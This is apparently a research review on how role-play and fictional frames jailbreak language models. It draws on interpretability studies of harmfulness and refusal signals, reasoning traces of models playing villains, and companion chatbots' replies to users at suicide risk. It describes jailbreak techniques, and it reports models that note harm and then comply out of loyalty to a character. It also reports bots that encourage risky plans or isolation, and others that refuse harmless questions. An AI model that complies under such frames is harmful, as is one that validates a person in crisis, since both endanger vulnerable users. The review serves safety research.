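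The evidence also depends on whether researchers are really measuring harmfulness. He et al. trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe prompts from harmful ones by their hidden states. When they translated the probe's direction into words, they got words of agreement and refusal. A sceptic could therefore argue that the probe measures the model's readiness to refuse, which everyone already agrees a successful jailbreak reduces. Ball et al. faced a similar problem because they measured at the end of the instruction, where the hidden states may already reflect the decision to refuse. They repeated the analysis with an average over the whole prompt and found a similar but mostly weaker pattern.

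Different explanations may fit different jailbreaks. *HARC* reports that one persona jailbreak weakened the model's refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal intact, while another jailbreak, which recast requests as computer code, suppressed both. This suggests that during role-play the model may usually still register the harm, but a single persona prompt is weak evidence about stories and research claims.

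### Noticing a person in danger is a different task

Jailbreak studies start with a request the model should refuse, but a disclosure of suicidal thoughts often contains no such request. Goel and colleagues suggest that recognising harmful content, deciding where to set a boundary and writing a supportive reply may be separate processes, although their experiments don't isolate them.

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, drawing on their work at Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service. Software has had some success at finding suicide risk in stored material such as social-media posts and clinical notes. The researchers call detection during a live chatbot conversation "a meaningfully different task", because the chatbot has to infer the risk from incomplete information while the conversation unfolds, perhaps over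 months and several sessions. Young people often speak indirectly and spread the signs across many messages. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026) adds that what young people say depends on their stage of development and immediate social situation.

A user might spend three weeks writing a story about a woman who has stopped answering her sister's calls, then mention that his own sister has been ringing all weekend. Neither message is harmful, so a researcher looking for a suppressed harmfulness signal might find that there was no signal to suppress. A good listener would still wonder whether the two were connected, and ask.

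Clinical researchers also worry that a model will withdraw from a user who discloses suicide risk, a response that a jailbreak study might count as a success. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one model, OLMo-2-32b, rarely invited such users to keep talking. According to the study, this could stigmatise someone who came to a chatbot to work through their feelings.

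The remedies can also conflict. Qin and colleagues train their model not to mention that it is an AI when it refuses, so that the refusal doesn't spoil the story. That makes sense when a fictional thief declines to help with a crime, but someone who discloses suicidal thoughts may need the chatbot to step out of its role. The character in the Garcia case didn't do so in the best-known exchange.

If noticing danger is a separate skill, a model could resist every known jailbreak and still fail to notice danger, and stronger refusals wouldn't help. A model might also identify a crisis when asked to classify a message, but reply badly to the same message. *Between Help and Harm* (2026) tests these two abilities separately. One model sorts messages into categories such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or no crisis, and five models then reply to the same messages without seeing the category. The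 study's human experts agreed only moderately on the categories, so even a good test of recognition will contain some disputed answers.

Single messages also leave out the gradual build-up that concerns Zuromski and colleagues. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) comes closer to what they ask for, because its simulated users talk with a chatbot for up to 20 turns. The users have one of four levels of risk, from none to immediate, and differ in how openly they disclose it. Clinicians rate the conversations.

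Jailbreak research still applies to part of the problem. The alleged exchange about fiction in the Raine case closely resembles what jailbreak researchers study. But it followed months of disclosures, and the jailbreak tests by Chowdhury and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues include no such history.

### A stated frame is usually true

Most people who say they are writing a novel probably are, so on this view a chatbot should normally believe them. Treating writers, students and prevention workers with suspicion would insult many people in order to catch a few false claims. Excessive caution is also a problem. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused to engage with apparently harmless questions about suicide.

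The first version of OpenAI's published rules, from 2024, leaned this way. Its defaults, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included assuming the best intentions from users and developers and asking clarifying questions when necessary. The second default seems to conflict with the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI forbade ChatGPT from asking users what they meant, although the company may have had different rules for different situations.

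OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader reason. OpenAI argues that it would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. The passage isn't about suicide, but a company that second-guesses every stated purpose raises a similar worry, because it is partly deciding who may read and write about death.

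People who hold this view can also argue that someone who gives a false reason is partly responsible for what follows, as a client who lies to a lawyer shares the blame for bad advice. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on this kind of argument. It is more persuasive when the user is a calculating adult than when the user is a teenager in crisis. They can also argue, without assigning blame, that we should judge a reply by the information available when the model wrote it.

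That version can also give grounds for criticising a chatbot, because earlier messages are evidence of whether a request is only fiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for help writing a despairing character and 10 of them are really describing themselves. A chatbot that treats every request as fiction is right 99% of the time. Now suppose that 8 of those 10 had already told the chatbot they were suicidal, as had 20 of the other 990. Of the 28 people who had disclosed this, 8 are describing themselves, or 29%. A chatbot with access to the earlier messages should be much less confident that the request is only fiction.

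### A company should design for frames it can foresee

The argument for putting the duty on companies is that if they can foresee that some people will give a false frame, they should build a product that can handle one, much as a car maker designs for drivers who brake late. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

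People may also change the frame without any plan to deceive. Zuromski and colleagues discuss a study in which testers first said they were at high risk and then presented later questions as hypothetical or academic. Many models ignored the first statement once the new frame appeared. Zuromski and colleagues note that real users might naturally redirect a conversation this way. For example, someone who has just said something frightening may switch to a hypothetical out of embarrassment, which would be a reason to look back at the earlier messages.

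*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of 11 studies, concludes that safe and effective performance depends mainly on whether the designers had a clinical purpose, rather than on the underlying technology. This is some evidence that better design can make a difference, but clinical chatbots often do a narrower job for people who have sought out that kind of help. The comparison therefore can't show how much a general-purpose chatbot would gain from the same care in design.

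A company can believe that most people who say they are writing a novel are telling the truth and still design its chatbot for those who aren't. The two sides disagree most over requests for details that someone could use to hurt themselves, because a company can't take the answer back if the frame was false. People who want companies to plan for false frames can argue that a scene can be moving without such details, while those who favour trust can reply that some researchers need them.

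### Where the views part

Steering could help to show whether a model still registers the harm under a frame. Researchers would raise only the harmfulness signal at the request. This should restore the refusal if the frame works by lowering perceived harm. If the frame instead weakens the link between perceived harm and refusal, the change should do little, and researchers would have to intervene nearer the start of the answer. A fair test would need a measure of harmfulness that doesn't also track refusal, and the same models and frames throughout.

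Zhao and colleagues propose using the harmfulness signal as a built-in detector of harmful requests, which they call Latent Guard. It could catch framed requests only to the extent that the frame leaves the signal intact.

Researchers could test whether these findings apply to people in danger by taking conversations in which risk builds up without a single harmful request and running each one with and without a fictional frame. If the harmfulness signal rose at the points where clinicians became concerned, findings about jailbreaks would probably also apply to disclosures. If it did not rise when clinicians were alarmed, that would be a reason to treat recognition as a separate problem. The conversations would probably have to be simulated at first, because Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on live detection in the chatbots people use.

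How far a chatbot should trust a stated frame depends on how often such frames are true, especially after a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Companies hold conversations that could help answer this, although a transcript often doesn't show whether the user was really writing a novel. If most frames were true even after a disclosure, that would favour taking users at their word. The case for trust would also be stronger if one gentle question drove writers away or blocked prevention work, but if writers simply answered and carried on, there would be little reason not to ask.

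Such evidence can show what a company could have foreseen and what the user had already told the model. How much responsibility a person in crisis who gives a false reason bears is a moral question and, in the lawsuits, also a legal one.

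## Does the sign of harm survive inside the model?

When a role-play frame stops a model from refusing, the sign of harm usually remains strong where the model processes the request but is much weaker a few tokens later, where the model is about to begin its answer. This is the most likely interpretation of the studies so far, although some report that the frame hides the harm altogether. Much of the disagreement may come from teams measuring at different points in the prompt.

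### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers usually read hidden states at the last token of a prompt, a formatting marker after the user's words. At that token, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them, while they grouped by harmfulness earlier, at the last token of the user's words.

They scored jailbreaks on both readings by checking which cluster each hidden state was closer to. The refusal scores were negative overall, so at the end of the prompt the jailbreaks resembled requests that the model accepts. The harmfulness scores stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak but not others, so even this study, the best-known evidence that the signal survives, doesn't show that it always does.

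In Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request made the model refuse it. Zhao and colleagues therefore couldn't tell from a refusal whether they had changed the model's judgement of harm or its habit of refusing. To separate the two, they also used the question from the cake example, which asks whether the request could cause harm. A model that judged the request harmful should answer with an agreeable word ("Certainly"), while a habit of refusing would still favour a negative one.

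The test is clever but narrow, because the model was allowed only two answers, and answering "No" to a question isn't the same as refusing a request. It is still unknown whether models have anything closer to a decision not to help.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, checks whether a request's hidden state lies nearer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. On harmful prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion, Latent Guard caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 17.8%.

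That gap is one of the largest they report. Overall, they describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and better in some cases. Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, all of which the model had answered. But it caught the other three-quarters, which it could not have done if persuasion had removed the harmfulness signal it relies on.

The signal also lasted when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests: the models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness reading stayed largely the same. They also found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A direction built from requests about burglary and fraud may therefore be a poor measure of harm in a request about suicide.

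### Why other studies see the signal drop

Ball and colleagues started with 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, and tried them on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To build a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of the words. They then measured how closely the hidden states of jailbroken requests aligned with that direction.

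In most of the models, the internal representation at the end of the instruction pointed less along the harmfulness direction for successful jailbreaks than for plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the drop was a poor predictor of how often a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak built around writing poems produced one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Another, which gives the model an immoral persona, produced a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and worked about 96% of the time.

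This comparison is weaker than it looks because Ball and colleagues took these readings only from successful jailbreaks. If a type of jailbreak works a third of the time, its average describes only that third. A better test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same jailbreak.

The version that Ball and colleagues published in March 2026 adds a 26th jailbreak type and three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak. It also reports how much their defence, which subtracts a jailbreak's direction from the hidden states, depends on the harmfulness component of that direction. The defence depended mostly on that component in Vicuna 13B but very little in MPT 7B. In Vicuna, subtracting the full directions left only 2.3% of previously successful jailbreaks working. When the researchers first removed the harmfulness component from the directions, 48% still worked, not far below the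 66% that worked after subtracting a random direction. In MPT, removing the component raised the figure only from 4.5% to 6.6%.

#### The place of measurement

Ball and colleagues measure at what they call the last token of the instruction. This token is the formatting marker that closes the user's turn, so their measurement may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If the measurement does reflect this, a successful jailbreak should score low whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

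As an invented example, suppose a plain harmful request scores 5 at the marker, with 2 coming from its harmfulness and 3 from the coming refusal. A jailbreak that removes only the refusal lowers the score to 2. A researcher who took the whole score as harmfulness would wrongly conclude that the model now registered less than half as much harm, even though the harmfulness part was still 2.

With Ball and colleagues' second measure, the average over the whole prompt, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. The place of measurement therefore probably explains part of the drop, but it's hard to tell how much. By their description, they built the direction differently for the second measure but still compared it with hidden states around the end of the instruction, where the model's upcoming refusal could also have affected the reading.

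*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *JailbreakLens*, also reads the last token of the prompt, so the same doubt applies. He, Wang and colleagues trained probes on five open models and tested seven jailbreak methods layer by layer. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classed most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. That means little, because they became about 99% accurate only after around the tenth.

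The later layers are more informative. In the final layers, the probes still classed a method that uses a fictional scenario as safe, while two methods in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt were by then classed as harmful. The fiction result is probably the best evidence that a frame can keep a model from recognising harm. But as with *JailbreakLens*, the probes may have measured the model's readiness to refuse. He and colleagues caution that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the same distinction when it decides whether to refuse.

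They also examined attention heads, small units within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 2 7B, they identified one head that promotes words of refusal and another that promotes words of agreement. On their scale, 1 is the refusal head's normal strength on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal strength on safe ones. Under the fictional scenario, the refusal head fell to 0.10 and the agreement head reached 1.00. In Llama 2 13B, the refusal head fell only to 0.70.

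Under a jailbreak that adds a string of nonsense, the refusal head in the smaller model stayed at 1.00, but the agreement head rose from about zero to 0.98. A part of the model that normally helps produce a refusal can therefore be fully active even when the model answers.

Harmfulness readings at the last token of the user's own words can also depend on what that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found this dependence in 71 of 75 training runs. If most harmful examples ended in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, a direction could sort them well by detecting punctuation. A single-token reading is therefore safer when the harmful and harmless requests end alike, though this finding doesn't show that Zhao and colleagues' clusters came from punctuation.

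### Matched requests inside the same role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Both requests in a pair sit inside the same role-play, so subtracting one request's hidden states from the other's should cancel most of what the role-play adds. They also average over all the tokens of the request, which makes the result less dependent on the last token.

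The role-plays cast the model as an academic analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester or a historian. They are closer to a research frame than to a novel or a conversation with a companion character. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With role-play, the average refusal rate across the four settings was never above 10.4%.

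#### The projection score

To measure how much of the sign of harm remains, Chowdhury and colleagues compare two differences. Call *r* the difference between the average hidden state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, without role-play. Call *δ* (delta) the same difference with role-play. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

**score = (δ · r) / (r · r)**

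The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A score near 1 means role-play left the difference about as strong as before in its original direction, while a score near 0 means almost none of it remains in that direction.

Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers and that *r* is (4, 0). If *δ* at the request is (3, 1), then *δ · r* is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0, or 12, and *r · r* is 16. The score is 12/16, or 0.75. If *δ* where the answer begins is (0.4, 0.5), the top of the fraction is only 1.6 and the score is 0.10. (The study calculates a separate *r* for each of these places. This example uses the same one for both to keep the arithmetic short.)

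A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk, changed direction, or both. In the example, (0.4, 0.5) has a length of about 0.64, compared with 4 for *r*, and points well away from *r*. In the study, Llama's difference at the start of the answer shrank to 29% of its original length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to its original direction. The difference at the request kept 99% of its length and had a similarity of 0.81.

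#### What the scores show

Chowdhury and colleagues took the harmful requests that each model had refused without role-play, and split them by whether the model still refused with it. These are the average scores in the last quarter of the layers, for requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | Where the answer begins, refusal lost | Where the answer begins, refusal kept |
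|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no refusals kept | 0.07 | no refusals kept |

At the request, the scores were nearly the same whether or not the model stopped refusing. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, they were even slightly higher when it stopped. If these role-plays worked by making the request itself look harmless, the scores should have been clearly lower in those cases. Where the answer begins, however, the scores were 0.09 to 0.14 when the model stopped refusing and 0.26 to 0.30 when it still refused. A second collection, HarmBench, showed the same pattern.

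Even when a model kept refusing, about 70% of the original difference had disappeared by the time the answer began. A fairly weak signal can therefore be enough for a refusal. These results don't identify a level below which refusal fails.

The signal at the request survived partly because such models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't affect the hidden states there. The persona and part of the scenario came before the request and could have weakened the signal, but they did so only slightly.

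The comparison has some other weaknesses:

- The plain requests came with a short system prompt and the role-played ones did not, except in Gemma, where neither had one. Gemma shows the same pattern, so the missing prompt probably isn't the main cause.
- For three of the models, the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases. By that method, Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on about half of them, labelled by a language model, it refused 98.8%. The phrase matching may have missed many refusals, which would put some requests in the wrong group.
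- Some groups were tiny. In the academic setting, Llama lost 453 refusals and kept 4. The gap remained when the researchers left out the small groups.

The scores are also averages over many requests, so they can't show whether a model registered the harm in one conversation. Even when a score is low, the model may still hold the information in a form that the score doesn't measure.

### Putting the signal back

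Chowdhury and colleagues' steering test restores the part of the signal that role-play removes. In the example, this part is *r* − *δ* = (4, 0) − (0.4, 0.5) = (3.6, −0.5). In the actual test, the researchers added the corresponding vector to the hidden states where the answer begins.

With the best choice of layer and strength, this restored every lost refusal in Llama in all four settings. In Qwen2.5, it restored between 71% and 100% of them. The results for Qwen3 were uneven. On AdvBench, refusals rose by 99.2 percentage points in the security-testing setting but only 0.2 points in the military one.

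These results are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to calculate it. The opposite edit supports the same conclusion, though again not in every model. When they removed the original difference from harmful requests without role-play, Llama stopped refusing about 95% of the AdvBench requests, while Qwen3's refusal rate fell by at most 6.4 percentage points.

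So hidden states where the answer begins can control whether a model refuses, but the edits might simply push it towards refusing anything.

Another set of edits gives some reason to suspect this. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each role-play into a persona, a scenario and the instructions after the request, then shifted the hidden states to undo the effect of one part at a time. Undoing the scenario's effect, with no persona in the prompt, cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. But refusals of the matching harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and by 87.4 points in Gemma, from 1.2% to 88.6%.

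A more precise edit in Llama worked better. The researchers ran each request without the scenario, recorded the output of three attention heads, and copied it into the run with the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. This edit may have been more selective because it used each request's own recorded output, whereas the other edit applied the same change to every request.

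The edit also shows that the scenario affects refusal partly through a few identifiable components, at least in this model and the security-testing role-play. But the harmless answers were poor to begin with. A judge model rated only 14.3% of them useful and 57.4% repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so they aren't good evidence that a helpful chatbot would stay helpful after the edit. Chowdhury and colleagues also don't know whether the edit works by restoring the difference that their score measures.

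Developers would probably prefer to strengthen the link during training, because edits like these require access to the model while it runs. *HARC* proposes extra training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes the reply. Training on the reply matters because a model can represent content in its own reply as harmful and still keep writing. *HARC* reports better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of general ability. A tighter link to refusal would suit requests for suicide methods, but not disclosures of suicidal thoughts.

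### From general harm to suicide

There is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to very small models. Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B in the security-testing role-play, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. When a refusal gave way to a harmful answer, the average score across all layers was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 where the answer began. When the model kept refusing, the score where the answer began was 0.17. The larger model resisted this role-play much better than the small ones, but when it failed, the internal pattern was similar.

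They also tested Qwen3-14B with its reasoning trace switched on, and it still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the role-played AdvBench requests. They took their reading just before the trace began, so the low score doesn't rule out that the model later wrote about the harm.

All these studies use general harmful requests, and almost all use open models much smaller than the leading chatbots. If harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, a strong signal for smuggling doesn't show that there is one for suicide, even when the user openly asks for a method. It is even weaker evidence that a model would recognise the risk in a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, which may contain nothing to refuse.

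In three of Chowdhury and colleagues' models, adding only a persona to a harmful request raised the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 percentage points on average, and adding only a scenario raised it by 5.4. The full role-play, which included instructions about what to write, raised it from 13.9% to 80.2%. A companion character doesn't usually come with such instructions, so the persona alone might have little of this effect. But a user may talk to the same character for months, and a single-message test can't measure how that affects the signal.

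It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to deployed chatbots, because their makers train them differently and may change them often. Outside researchers usually can't read these chatbots' hidden states, but the companies could take the same measurements on their own models. Until someone does, the studies make it plausible that a chatbot could register the harm in a request presented as fiction and answer it anyway. They can't establish that this happened in the exchange about fiction that the Raine family alleges.

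## What models write in their reasoning when playing a role

Reasoning traces provide evidence without requiring access to hidden states. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, models playing villains often wrote in their reasoning that a request was harmful and then complied. This finding applies only partly to the court cases, because the companion characters in those cases were mostly affectionate and the people talking to them were in distress.

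### Eighty characters and 400 harmful requests

The study used 80 characters at four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. It paired each character with five harmful requests, making 400 cases. Qin and colleagues adapted the requests from persuasive jailbreaks, so the requests put some pressure on the model even without a character.

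Eight models received the requests in three forms: with no character to play, with a character and the original request, and with a character and a version of the request that another model had rewritten as a scene from the character's world. An automated judge decided whether each reply complied.

Four of the models (DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32b and Qwen3-8b) also produced reasoning traces that the researchers could read. For each trace, the judge decided whether the model had identified the request as harmful and which justifications it had written for complying, and quoted a short passage as evidence.

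Two of the researchers checked 200 cases by hand. They report 97% agreement on the justifications and a kappa of 0.87 on whether the model complied (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems, because several justifications were rare and it is easy to agree that something is absent. A second judge model gave similar overall results on 400 cases, so the findings probably don't depend on one judge's quirks.

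In the villain scenes, the risk was mentioned in 54% to 93% of the reasoning traces, depending on the model. Yet DeepSeek and the two Qwen models complied with 73.5% to 86.0% of the requests. Even at the lowest of these rates, each of the three must have both mentioned the risk and complied in at least a quarter of the scenes.

### Loyalty to the role

The most common justification was that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. The judge found it in 89.9% to 93.9% of the villain traces from DeepSeek and the two Qwen models. The argument that the harm didn't matter because the scenario was fictional appeared in only 3.1% to 8.1% of them.

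These models mostly wrote about the role as an obligation, which is surprising if one thinks a story works by persuading the model that nothing in it is real. But the prompts had given them a part to play. Someone who asks for help with a novel gives the model a different reason to comply, and "it is only a story" might be much more common in response to those requests.

One of the three models noted the risk in only 54% of its traces but wrote the loyalty argument in about 90% or more, so at least a third of its traces contained the argument without any mention of risk. In those traces, the model may have been working out what the character would do, which all role-play requires. It makes sense to call the argument an excuse only when the model has also noted the harm.

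GPT-OSS-20B noted the risk most often. It wrote the loyalty argument in only 17.2% of its villain traces and complied with just 4.0% of the requests, so it usually refused even when it made the argument. Its training may explain this. OpenAI, which made the model, has developed deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about safety rules before they answer. A model trained this way may give less weight to the character's wishes. GPT-OSS-20B also scored lowest of the eight models for staying true to its characters in these scenes, so it may not have fully taken on the roles. But its refusals could also have lowered that score, since a standard refusal is out of character for a villain.

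### Does the trace show what the model knew?

Qin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning traces were merely justifications for answers the models would have given anyway. They hid the final replies and asked an independent judge to predict from the traces alone whether the model would comply. The predictions were correct 93.5% of the time.

This makes it very unlikely that the traces are unrelated to the answers, but it doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answers. A model that was already going to comply may write a trace that leads to that reply, and a judge could predict the reply just as well. The judge may also have relied on a plan for the reply, in which case its predictions would be little help in working out whether the remarks on risk had any effect.

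Researchers could get better evidence by deleting the loyalty argument from the trace, letting the model continue from that point, and checking whether it refuses more often. To test whether the trace leaves out influences on the model's answer, they could add something to the prompt that reliably changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it.

Qin and colleagues tested one method, SafePath, that changes the start of the trace by inserting a short reminder to think about safety first. On cases held back from training, Qwen3-8b complied with 25.8% of requests without SafePath and 33.0% with it. Such a reminder therefore doesn't guarantee a safer answer, which is a reason not to read too much into a sentence about risk that the model wrote itself.

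Qin and colleagues cite some studies in which explicit reasoning helps a model find the relevant policy and decide more safely, and others in which attackers hijack the reasoning trace and the model uses it to plan harm. Both sets of studies suggest that a trace can affect the answer, but neither shows that the trace is a complete record of the model's reasoning.

A model can apparently write about the harm in its reasoning trace even when its hidden states show little sign of it just before the trace begins, perhaps because it can still draw on the request itself. Chowdhury and colleagues found that little of the sign of harm remained in Qwen3-14B's hidden states at that point. Qin and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and both wrote about the risk in more than half of the villain scenes. The two studies used different role-plays, so this comparison is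 only rough.

Only four of the eight models had readable traces, so the explanation for the others rests on their behaviour.

### Why a hero is safer than a villain

Playing a paragon made most of the models safer than playing nobody. These are the percentages of harmful requests with which each model complied:

| Model | No character | Paragon, request unchanged | Paragon, request as a scene | Villain, request unchanged | Villain, request as a scene |
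|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.1 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 40.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-70b | 55.7 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 35.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32b | 57.9 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8b | 48.7 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

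Staying in character can also explain this, since a model playing Superman could do so by refusing. A character can make a model less safe without being malicious. In the rewritten scenes, Qwen3-32b complied with 83.7% of requests as an egoist, nearly as many as when playing a villain, and LLaMA3.1-70b complied more often as an egoist (76.1%) than as a villain.

Comparing the two role-play conditions helps separate the effect of the character from that of the scene. Playing a villain made no difference to compliance in CoSER-8B, a model built for role-play, but playing a villain in a suitable scene raised it to 40.0%. In Gemini-3-Flash and the Qwen models, playing a villain raised compliance without a scene, and adding one had little further effect. The Qwen models were considerably safer when they played paragons in a scene than when they played them without one. It seems a scene can strengthen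 whatever the character already encourages, but not in every model.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the villains had simply received easier requests. Without a character, Qwen3-32b complied with 60.0% of the requests assigned to paragons and 60.0% of those assigned to villains, so the two sets were about equally difficult. The researchers then swapped them. Paragons complied with 27.0% of their own requests and 18.0% of the villains', while villains complied with 59.0% of either set. The character clearly mattered more than the request. But 59.0% is no higher than the rate without a character, so the swap supports the protective effect of a paragon better than the harmful effect of a villain. (Qin and colleagues advise against merging these figures with their main results.)

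*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of good characters, reporting that in early studies, simply prompting a model with a positive persona provided only limited protection. The two accounts are compatible, because even when playing paragons, six of the eight models complied with 14.0% to 25.0% of the requests in the rewritten scenes. That is a large improvement but not a reliable safeguard.

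A similar pattern appears on real platforms. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested characters on 16 platforms with 5,000 harmful questions per platform. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and humble, optimistic and diplomatic characters did so about 10 points less often. Characters who liked the user were slightly safer overall, and friends were somewhat safer than average, but lovers were among the less safe groups.

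These differences are much smaller than the gap between the platforms, which averaged 65.1% unsafe answers, and general-purpose models without a character, at 17.7%. On an average platform, a humble character would still answer unsafely more than half the time. The underlying model, the platform's design and the role-play setting therefore probably matter more than whether a character is kind.

### When the character is caring and the user is in distress

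An affectionate character has little reason to help with a burglary, but it has strong reasons to comfort the user, agree with them and stay close. A model that prioritises staying in such a role may not produce anything that looks like compliance with a harmful request, but it might tell a lonely person that the two of them need nobody else.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, set up Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend and had a language model play users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 90.9% were supportive or echoed the user, and only 1.4% set a boundary or rejected what the user had said. Overall, 15.2% of replies were harmful, but when the user stated a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful because they encouraged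 the plan or treated it as understandable.

Replika did better when the danger was explicit. None of its replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts were labelled harmful, compared with 46.9% in the one about a depressed user withdrawing from others. In one reply, it told the user, "You don't need anyone else." Character.AI, tested the same way, gave harmful replies 35.7% of the time, again mostly by being supportive at the wrong moment.

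The labels are less reliable than the pattern. A language model assigned them, and it agreed with the human labels on 86.8% of the 250 replies that the researchers checked. If about 15% of that sample was harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time. There were also few replies per scenario, so a rate of zero for active suicidal thoughts is little reassurance.

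Liao and colleagues found that Replika averaged 6.0 harmful behaviours per conversation when simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts, and 18.0 when they moved on to a plan. Their judge counted nine kinds of harm and could flag one reply several times, while Juneja and Lomidze gave each reply a single label, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. The app may also have changed between the studies.

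Their Character.AI results are the closest thing here to a direct test of a companion's personality, because a best friend, a therapist and a bully all ran on the same model. The therapist showed at least five harmful behaviours in 92.5% of conversations, compared with 86.7% for the bully and 85.0% for the friend. If Qin and colleagues' finding carried over simply, the bully should have been clearly the worst. Once users were planning suicide, the friend's average doubled from 10.6 harmful behaviours to 21.2, and it had the largest increases in encouraging the plan, making suicide seem normal or admirable, and giving harmful information.

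Across the companion apps, replies at the planning stage shamed the user less often but confirmed harmful beliefs more often. The Character.AI personas also seemed to recognise the risk less often at this stage. The judge rated the risk as fully recognised in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a plan. These ratings are based on the replies alone, and a judge may respond differently to more explicit messages.

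In a small pilot, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and put six harmful proposals to ten chatbots. The two companion bots endorsed an average of 3.5 of the six, and the eight therapy bots endorsed 1.5. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three, including both companion bots, missed a depressed girl's veiled wish to die, expressed as wanting to join her AI friend. A companion bot can easily interpret those words as the declaration of love they would be within a romantic role-play.

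Companion chatbots may handle conversations about suicide badly for reasons unrelated to the characters they play. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that only 7 of 15 companions had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 general assistants. A company that hasn't written a policy may not have trained its model for these conversations.

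There is less evidence from real users. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI companions and identified three things that shape risk: the character's personality, the user's existing problems, such as depression or loneliness, and risky patterns of conversation. They then had 102 people talk to characters for a week and followed them for another week without the characters. More vulnerable users often felt better during use, but some had worse depressive symptoms afterwards. The study excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis. It also had no group that used no companion, so it is hard to tell what caused the change.

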